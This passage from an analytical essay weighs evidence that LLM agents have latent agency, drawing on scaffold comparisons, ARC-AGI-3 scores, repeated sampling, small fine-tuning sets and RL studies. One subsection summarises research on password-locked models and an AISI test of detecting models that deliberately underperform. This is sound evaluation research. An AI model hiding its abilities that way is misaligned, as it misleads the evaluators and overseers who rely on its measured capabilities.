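Three of the models were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, listed from weakest to strongest. On Level 1 questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus answered 56% of those questions correctly in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. The Level 2 gap was 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffolds affected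 the models differently, but not in the predicted direction, so Starace rejected the prediction.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs in which Anthropic's service returned an error that the testing software couldn't read. If those runs count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. The ReAct agents also had a web browser instead of the search tool the other agents had, and they had no text editor, so the tools may explain some of the difference.

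Starace also switched off reasoning for every model, partly to control costs. A reasoning model normally does much of its planning before it acts, so without reasoning it had more to gain from a scaffold with a separate planning step. The study is good evidence that dependence on scaffolds doesn't automatically shrink as models improve, but the gaps might be smaller with reasoning on.

Starace also measured how well agents recover from failed tool calls, which is closer to what people mean by agency. When a tool call failed during a Level 2 question, the agents still answered correctly 38% of the time in ReAct, 57% in Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. AutoGPT had been bad at recovering from its mistakes, and a general-purpose scaffold seems to have helped with this without any extra training. Starace suggests that the rater may catch an error, or that a written plan may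 remain usable after a step fails, but hasn't tested either explanation.

### Scaffolds from the model's maker, and what they cost

A model's score also varies widely with its scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents carry out practical tasks through a command line. Guo and colleagues found 20 models that people had tried in at least three scaffolds. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points, and 14 of the 20 models had a gap of at least 10. The gap was 15.7 points for GPT-5 and 20.8 for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. A leaderboard may exaggerate these gaps, because popular models attract more entries and entrants can tune their scaffolds to the benchmark. Even so, these scores don't suggest that newer models have stopped benefiting from scaffolds.

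A model may do better in a scaffold that resembles the one it trained with. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, tested agents on 138 tasks grouped into longer scenarios that averaged about 90 tool calls and could last hours. They found what they call a "home-field advantage". Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did especially well in Anthropic's own agent software, and open-source models also did best in particular scaffolds.

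The Terminal-Bench leaderboard contains two exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 got its lowest score, 58.0%, in Anthropic's Claude Code and its highest, 76.4%, in an outside scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro also got its lowest score in its maker's scaffold. This may be because Anthropic and Google build these products for a wide range of users, while a leaderboard entrant needs to do well only on command-line tasks. If so, the extra points are weak evidence of how either model would handle other work.

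Two scaffolds can also produce similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds, once on each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in one scaffold and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%. With only 50 tasks, most of these differences could easily be due to chance. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

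The true ratio may be smaller. Goose's reported total for Qwen comes to about 13,500 tokens per task, or roughly 750 per turn, which is surprisingly low for an agent that rereads a growing transcript. Vats and Golev think differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain part of the gap.

They also found that each scaffold had its own pattern of failure, whichever model was inside it. Agents in Goose tended to stop when stuck, while agents in OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns. The scaffold can therefore affect how long an agent persists and what it does when it can't make progress, though both are easy to mistake for traits of the model.

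In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The tasks ranged from setting up a simulation to identifying an unknown molecule. They estimated that differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical model could explain, while the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

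These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds Ríos-García and colleagues chose. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, differ greatly in ability. The two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling, run the model in a similar loop. The scaffold would presumably have accounted for much more if the researchers had compared three nearly equal models in a bare loop and an elaborate one.

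They also tried giving an agent more extreme help, the opening steps of an earlier successful run. In some routine work, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps were enough to improve its results. In tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. This is quite good evidence that the model itself lacked the necessary ability, though all three models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

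### Games without instructions

Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems, so its success at coding is weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar work. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark of small video games meant to be unlike anything a model has practised. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

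Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered including it only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen it before. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would solve all of them.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For a level that a human baseline player finishes in h actions and the agent finishes in a actions,

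S = (h/a)²

up to a limit slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times the human baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only 1/15 of the total. An agent that completed the first level of every such game at human speed, and nothing else, would score 6.7%.

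When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation also listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Each model received a short prompt telling it to win the game, with no outside tools or advice about how to play. Its full replies stayed in the record for later turns.

### Why ARC Prize preferred a bare scaffold

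The foundation chose this bare setup because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers around it. Anyone who has seen the public games can write a scaffold that wins them. To show this, the foundation released one that gets 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves. The foundation keeps most of its games private and doesn't report scores on the public ones on its official leaderboard.

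The foundation also tested less blatant kinds of help. Researchers built scaffolds after seeing three of the public games, and the foundation tried them on the rest. One scaffold raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model could therefore perceive and play at least some of these games, given the right strategy. But the strategy didn't work on every game, and the agent couldn't find another by itself. Both results are consistent with the model following a script that helps only in the situations it covers.

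Newer models then did much better with the standard scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 about 30%, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September 2026. The scaffold contains no strategies for the games, so it can't explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. Ruthenis had used game-playing agents that get stuck in loops as an example of missing agency, but that example no longer holds up well for short games of this kind.

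Practice on similar games could explain part of the rise. The foundation found signs of such practice with its earlier benchmarks, which represented grids of coloured cells as numbers. In one test, Gemini 3 used the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't said which number stood for which colour. A developer could generate many imitation ARC-AGI-3 games and train a model on them. It is harder to prepare a model this way for the private games, which the designers deliberately made different from the public ones.

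### Two scores for one model

In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the standard scaffold. Its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol does much of its thinking in private reasoning, which the scaffold discarded after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them. The scaffold also began dropping the oldest messages once the transcript passed 175,000 characters.

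OpenAI let Sol keep its private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company has an interest in higher scores, but its changes added no information about the games.

ARC Prize later adopted a second scaffold of this kind, the Provider Adapter, which uses the context management that a model's maker designed for it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's scores on private games were 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. In another adapter run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

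TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol scored 7.8% in the standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. News reports often compared Sol's score with the 99.9% that Astra got in a different scaffold.

ARC Prize also ran Astra at different levels of reasoning effort. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard scaffold and 96.7% in the adapter. At that setting the model presumably had little private reasoning to keep, so a good record of the game may have mattered more than a record of its thoughts. Astra also scored 34 points higher in the adapter without reasoning than in the standard scaffold with maximum reasoning.

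A sceptic can argue that the standard scaffold is the better test of agency because it lets the model write any notes, and a general agent should be able to work out what it will need later and write that down. Astra did this skilfully, inventing a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans. One note listed three changes to make, in order, to two parts of a mechanism. But Astra still lost a large part of the score it could get with a better memory. On a longer project, a model would have more to remember, and choosing what to record would matter more.

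Someone who believes in latent agency can reply that the weights were the same in both runs and that the adapter contains no knowledge of how to play. People can remember what they thought a minute ago without writing it down. A human tester who forgot all their reasoning after each move might also play badly, and nobody would conclude that they couldn't plan.

The latent view seems more convincing for these games. By Millière and Rathkopf's standard, poor memory can fairly excuse a model's failures here, because keeping a record of its thoughts is mostly independent of exploring a game or forming a plan. The sceptic's point is stronger for work that lasts weeks, when no context window or summary will hold everything.

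ARC Prize now reports both scores. It says the standard scaffold allows a fair comparison between companies, and it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that scaffold. It calls Astra a major advance but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### A general scaffold against a specialised one

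Good memory is a general-purpose addition. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026), Sergey Rodionov tested how much a scaffold written for these games adds beyond general-purpose help. He ran agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the 25 public games. His general agent used the same code and prompts for games, mazes and command-line tasks. It could write files and run programs, and it received a description of the controls but no rules or solutions for any game.

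The specialised agent received no extra facts about the games either. Its scaffold sorted the records by level and attempt, required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, and restarted the level after a loss. The general agent could have done all of this itself.

Rodionov's results and OpenAI's earlier ones give four scores for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting on the public games.

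| Scaffold | What the model had | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Its own past replies, with the oldest messages dropped | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Its private reasoning and summaries of old messages | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent | Files, programs, images and a description of the controls | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's specialised agent | Organised records, automatic restarts and a required written account | 97.9% |

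The rows come from different experiments. For example, Rodionov allowed up to 1,500 actions on a level, while official runs stop much sooner. But the largest increase came with general-purpose tools, as both the latent view and the view that software can supply agency would predict. On the view that agency is missing, the specialised scaffold should have mattered more.

Two other reports suggest something similar about Claude Opus 5. TNW says that the model completed every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia, and Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims a score of 99.95% with its own scaffold. Both results come from the scaffolds' builders, and outside teams usually have access only to the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

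Rodionov tested two models at two levels of reasoning effort each. From the weakest combination to the strongest, the specialised agent beat the general one by 25.6, 20.7, 21.4 and 8.3 points. It removed about a third of the general agent's shortfall from a perfect score with the weakest combination, and about four-fifths with the strongest, where the shortfall was only 10.4 points. So whether stronger models need specialised help less depends on whether one measures the points gained or the share of the shortfall removed.

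A small addition to a general agent can bring it much closer to a specialised one. The agent already had instructions to restart after a loss and not at other times, but it didn't always apply them well. When Rodionov had a script restart the level instead, this closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between a slightly improved general agent and the specialised one.

A small change to the general agent also raised some scores. Rodionov replaced an instruction to keep working until the task was done with one to stop and report any difficulty. Nobody answered the reports, and a script just told the agent to carry on and reminded it of its goal. Game scores still rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and maze scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, while results on the command-line tasks changed little.

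Telling the agent to stop and think may have helped it reconsider, or may only have led it to use more tokens. All of Rodionov's improved agents used more tokens on the games, and he couldn't separate the two effects. Practice helped less reliably than reminders. Seven tutorial mazes lowered GPT-5.5's score on the next maze. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol benefited at one reasoning setting but had mixed results at the other.

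An agent can also build some of its own scaffold. When ARC Prize gave Astra an environment where it could run code, Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a navigation program, then added combat rules, a model of the guards' patrols and a program that checked its predictions against what happened. It worked out which tools it needed while learning an unfamiliar game, much as a human programmer would.

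### Help that moves into the weights

Scaffold comparisons don't measure the help a model has already received during training. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors by having them practise in interactive environments. Earlier scaffolds had to supply much of this. If a model no longer needs a separate planner, that may be because training taught it to plan.

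Reasoning has already moved from scaffolds into models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how outside researchers first prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step, and how OpenAI then developed its own system and eventually released the result as the model o1. The foundation expects the best general ideas from today's scaffolds to move into models too.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 wrote a scaffold that reran the tests after every edit. By 2026, the developer might have rewarded a model for thousands of successful repairs in which it reran the tests itself. The new model then does well in the minimal loop, which is a much shorter scaffold. But training has moved the help from the scaffold into the weights, and may have cost far more than the original script.

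The success of mini-SWE-agent shows that a recent model can direct its own work on software repairs, which GPT-4o did badly, but it does not show how much of that skill came from training on similar repairs.

The same problem affects the two Astra scores. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries, so the adapter resembles Astra's training conditions. Astra's 99.9% may reflect general ability that the standard scaffold hides, training that suits this kind of memory, or both.

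To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give copies of one base model different amounts of agent training, then run them in the same minimal loop on unfamiliar tasks. The studies described here used finished models, which combine text prediction with whatever training their developers added. The tools that Astra wrote for the maze don't show which explanation is right either. Astra had to work out the guards' patrols for itself, but OpenAI may well have trained it extensively to write programs that solve problems of that kind.

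## What prompting, repeated sampling and small training sets bring out

Ruthenis's third premise is that elaborate methods for drawing knowledge out of LLMs produce nothing of value. Researchers can test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, fine-tuning it on a few worked examples, or letting it work for longer, and measuring how much its scores rise. Scores in mathematics and coding have risen a lot, so the premise is wrong as a general claim. It is harder to say whether the same methods bring out agency.

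### Ten thousand attempts

The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100) is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Its chance in 500 attempts (pass@500) is over 99%, although the model is no better at any single attempt.

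Nobody knows p in advance. Researchers therefore make N attempts, count the correct ones, C, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

With two correct attempts out of ten, for example, pass@5 is about 78%. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Their most striking result came from Pythia-160M, a base model with 160 million weights. On 128 problems from the MATH set of mathematics questions, it scored 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

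Much of this could be luck. Every answer on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who guesses at random is right 0.1% of the time, so their pass@10,000 is above 99.99%. The information about which guess is right comes from the answer key. Picking one attempt out of 10,000 can supply up to 13.3 bits of information (log₂ 10,000), more than the roughly 10 bits needed to specify a number below 1,000.

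Computer programs are much harder to guess. Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tried on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, scored zero even with 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

Better models do more than guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct solutions to school mathematics problems and found that over 90% used valid reasoning, including most of those for problems the model rarely solved. But a model that can reason its way to a correct answer may still be unable to pick it out from its other attempts. Given 10,000 attempts at each problem in the MATH benchmark, the same model solved 98.4% of them at least once. Someone who doesn't already have the answers needs another way to choose among the attempts, and when the researchers tried majority voting and separate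 scoring models, the best result was 41.4%, less than a percentage point higher than with 100 attempts.

Repeated sampling also helped DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct when it ran as an agent in a scaffold. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs in a subset of SWE-bench on its first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt. Choosing one of 250 attempts adds at most 8 bits of information, far too little to specify a fix, so the model itself must have been able to write these fixes.

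This is good evidence of latent coding ability, but weaker evidence of latent agency. Each repair in this subset required changes to only one file. The agent also needed somebody to reset the project after every failure and run tests to identify a correct repair. As Patel points out, much other work can't be reset like this. Some researchers compare pass@k before and after RL to see whether training added anything new.

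### A thousand worked solutions

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can make a model more reliable on each attempt. Nesov's main example of a hidden ability comes from *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025). They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each one. They then chose 1,000 hard and varied questions and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, on Gemini's reasoning for those questions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

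The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when software replaced the stop signal with the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, which often led it to check its work. Doing this more than a few times brought no further improvement and could send the model into a loop.

The training examples probably taught the model a way of working more than mathematics. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, yet training on them helped. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16 correct answers instead of 15, a difference that could easily be chance on a test with 30 problems. More data can help, though. DeepSeek trained a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6%, or about 22 of the 30 problems.

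Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, got a similar result with 817 problems they selected from tens of millions. They also trained the same model on much larger public datasets, and trained an older model on their 817 examples.

| Starting model | Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% |
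| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 from LIMO | 57.1% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 817 from LIMO | 10.0% |

The starting score is ten points lower than the one Muennighoff and colleagues reported for the same model. Ye and colleagues averaged scores over 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used one attempt, so the exact size of either gain is uncertain.

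The last row of the table is the most informative. The two Qwen models have the same size and design, but the newer one was trained on better data, especially in mathematics and code. If the 817 examples had supplied the skill, they should have helped the older model nearly as much, so most of the skill must have come from the newer model's earlier training.

The gains also extended beyond the training problems. The model's score on a Chinese graduate entrance examination rose from 48.2% to 73.4%, although none of the 817 training problems was in Chinese. Its score on a set of hard science questions rose from 48.0% to 66.7%.

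It is less clear that the model got the skill from predicting text. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, most such projects fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen model instead of a base model. Both s1 and LIMO did this. Instruction tuning may have taught part of the skill, so *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes somewhat beyond the experiment when it concludes from s1 that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights".

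*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained on small sets could potentially solve as many questions as DeepSeek's R1 given enough attempts, but were inconsistent from one attempt to the next. This inconsistency would be a bigger handicap for an agent on a long job, where errors compound, than for a competition entrant. The paper also questioned whether careful selection of examples matters as much as the s1 and LIMO teams believed, since it made little difference whether the training problems resembled the test problems.

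### Seventy-eight agent runs

The same approach seemed to work for agents later in 2025. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights, on 78 records of software and research work. Four doctoral students had produced the records by working with GPT-5 on each task until it succeeded. The model's score on AgencyBench, which then had ten tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 coding examples from another dataset raised its score only to 47.8%. *LIMI* concludes that agency comes from carefully chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data.

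This is weaker evidence for Nesov's view than it would be if GLM-4.5 were a base model. Its developers had built it for agentic work, and Xiao and colleagues cite its 90.6% success rate at calling tools. The 78 examples may have brought out habits the model had learned in earlier agent training.

The examples are also long. They average 42,400 tokens each, about 3.3 million in total, and include GPT-5's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. That is still very little compared with the data used to train a large model, but it is enough to show how to handle many particular situations.

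Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the test. The students recorded all the runs in a command-line program, SII CLI, which the researchers also used for AgencyBench. The paper's example query asks for a web version of the board game Gomoku, starting with a basic board and ending with an advanced computer opponent. One of the ten test tasks is almost identical. The paper doesn't make clear whether the example was among the 78 training queries, but if it was, the model had trained on a near-copy of that task.

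Scores on other benchmarks rose much less. Xiao and colleagues report that the average rose from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that includes AgencyBench. The average of the other seven scores rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. Without the command-line program, GLM-4.5 averaged 48.7% on the same seven tests before any extra training. The program was therefore lowering GLM-4.5's scores, and the examples may have partly taught the model how to use it.

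The Gomoku query also specifies five stages of work in order, each with its own constraints and acceptance criteria. A model that completes them all has done substantial programming, but the user has already done much of the planning. LIMI shows that a small dataset can greatly improve a model already trained as an agent on work similar to the examples. LIMI provides little evidence that a model without agent training has general agency, or that 78 examples would prepare such a model for unfamiliar work.

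### Abilities that researchers hid

Nobody knows how much ability there is to find in an ordinary model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

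Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the locked ability. It sometimes also restored abilities in other subjects, including some locked behind a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers, RL often worked too, but less reliably.

In December 2025 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published a test of ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. One team trained some models to do badly under certain conditions, and another tried to identify them. Prompting didn't reliably recover the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration did. The same training sometimes improved models that hadn't been hiding anything, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

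These experiments support Nesov's warning that failed prompts are poor evidence that an ability is absent. But a locked model is an unusually easy case, because its ability worked until the researchers hid it, and unlocking it only restores the model's earlier behavior. A base model may have learned to plan, notice errors and change approach without ever having combined these skills in a month-long project. A single demonstration could be enough to restore a locked ability but far too little to teach a model that combination.

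### More time to work

An evaluator can also elicit better performance from an agent by letting it use more tokens, which requires no training and no new advice about the task. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%.

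Some cybersecurity tasks needed even more. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's own suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. For the leading models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, as AISI had found in March.

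The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), describes the main experiment in more detail. Six models ran in a simple loop that summarised older turns when the transcript got long and let the model submit an answer up to 999 times. The models attempted each task five times with feedback on whether their submissions were correct, and five times without.

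Gains on software were much smaller beyond the largest budgets that evaluators normally use. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. The 25% improvement therefore matters most to evaluators who stop their agents early. Gains beyond the usual budget averaged about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

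Some of these gains have the same weakness as the results from 10,000 attempts, because the main scores count a task as solved if any submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether its answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. Without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where McFadyen and colleagues found that models reached correct solutions and kept them. A coding agent can often check its own work by running the program.

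Even so, the budget results are better evidence about agency than any of the mathematics results. Ruthenis expected models to lose track of their goals as tasks grew, and an agent that has lost track of its goal gains little from another 10 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on the simulated network attack, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Several newer models were still improving at the largest budget, even though the scaffold contained no plan for them to follow.

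Token use also rose less steeply with task length than one might expect. AISI found that the tokens an agent needed grew roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the tokens by between about 1.6 and 2. This doesn't refute Ruthenis's prediction of steeply rising costs, because his prediction was about training and AISI's finding covers only tasks that some agent solved.

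AISI thinks extra computation helps most when agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, and less when feedback is absent, late or unreliable. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. All the models had extensive training after pretraining, so these results can't show whether predicting text or practising as agents taught them to keep going.

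### What a failure would have to look like

A test of latent agency should start with a base model that has had no agent training. None of s1, LIMO and LIMI does this. Recent web pages contain many records of agents at work, so an older base model would be better, provided it knew enough to do the individual steps. Researchers could then train the model on about 1,000 complete agent runs covering many kinds of work, including runs where the agent makes a mistake and recovers.

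A test of general agency would run the model in a minimal loop, with a large token budget, on long jobs unlike any in the training set. The main score should be how often a single run succeeds, because pass@k relies on an outside checker to choose the successful run, and part of general agency is recognising whether the work is finished or needs another approach.

The model should also attempt the steps of each job separately. Suppose it can convert each of the 300 files when asked and explain why two modules need special treatment, but keeps forgetting those modules when it does the whole job. That would be a failure of agency. If it can't convert the files individually either, it may just be bad at programming.

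The researchers would need to show that their method can find agency when it is there. They could train a capable agent to lose track of its task unless the prompt contains a password, then apply the same 1,000 runs to it. If the runs restored this agent's abilities but the base model still lost track of its task, that would be evidence against latent agency. The evidence would be stronger if extra tokens mostly produced longer loops.

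The failures of AutoGPT and simple prompts don't meet this standard, because prompting also failed to recover abilities that researchers knew the models had. Even a failure that met the standard would leave open whether much more training could build the agency that a thousand examples had not brought out.

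## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or surfaces old ones

When a thousand examples don't bring out all that developers want from a model, they usually turn to RL. Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new skills or only makes it do more often what it already did occasionally. If it teaches new skills, developers may be able to train agency into a model that lacks it. Otherwise, whatever agency an RL-trained agent has must come mostly from earlier training.

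### Learning from one's own attempts

The usual RL methods are on-policy, which means that a model learns only from attempts it has just made itself. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns the comparison of each attempt's reward, r, with the average into a number called the advantage:

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight attempts to fix the leap-year bug pass, each success gets an advantage (A) of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If none passes, there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

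If a model fixes a bug in 1% of its attempts, about 8% of batches of eight attempts will contain a success. If it fixes the bug once in 10,000 attempts, only about one batch in 1,250 will. A solution that the model never writes can't earn a reward. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, as in s1, doesn't have this limit, because another model can supply an approach that the learner would never try.

Practice on easier problems, as in Kokotajlo's curriculum, could make a very rare solution common enough for RL to reinforce, so RL isn't necessarily limited to repeating what a model already did.

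### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If RL adds skills, the trained model should solve problems that the original model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

The mathematics experiments used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and one Llama model with 8 billion. Other researchers had already trained versions of these models with RL. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems in GSM8K to the AIME competition, and every model got a plain prompt without worked examples.

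The RL-trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. One RL-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model and still lost the lead. Yue and colleagues also tracked a model during training. Its success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell.

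Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these figures to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, the base model's average chance of solving a problem at least once is about 96%, while the trained model usually misses B and averages about 56%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* attributes the crossing curves to this kind of trade-off. RL maximises the average reward, so it can make a model worse at some problems if this makes it better at others.

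Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were just guessing. On GSM8K, a base model solved 25 problems that it usually failed, and for 24 of them it wrote at least one valid solution. They found the same crossing pattern in programming, where a model can hardly pass all the tests by luck. The programming models had some instruction tuning or other training before RL, so that comparison shows what RL added to a partly trained model.

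They also measured the base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's solutions, which is lower when the base model assigns a text higher probability. The trained model's solutions resembled those the base model was most likely to write. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

A model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods mostly make a model more efficient at using those it has. They suggested that RL might do more with longer training, better exploration and practice in interactive environments.

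### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two months later, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' ability, because it includes right answers reached through flawed reasoning. They therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct.

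They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RL. On plain pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter count, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

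Wen and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights to judge the reasoning, because there were too many solutions to check by hand. They had it judge each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts themselves. Their reply is fairly convincing for AIME, but luck can't explain why base models also caught up in programming.

They also offer a proof that RL favours correct reasoning even when the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use correct reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use flawed reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.26. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.64 more than this and those with flawed reasoning 0.16 less, so training makes correct reasoning more common.

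But the proof assumes that the model already reasons correctly in some of its attempts, so it describes how RL strengthens an ability and doesn't show that RL can create one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* even lists Wen and colleagues among the researchers who think RL amplifies existing abilities.

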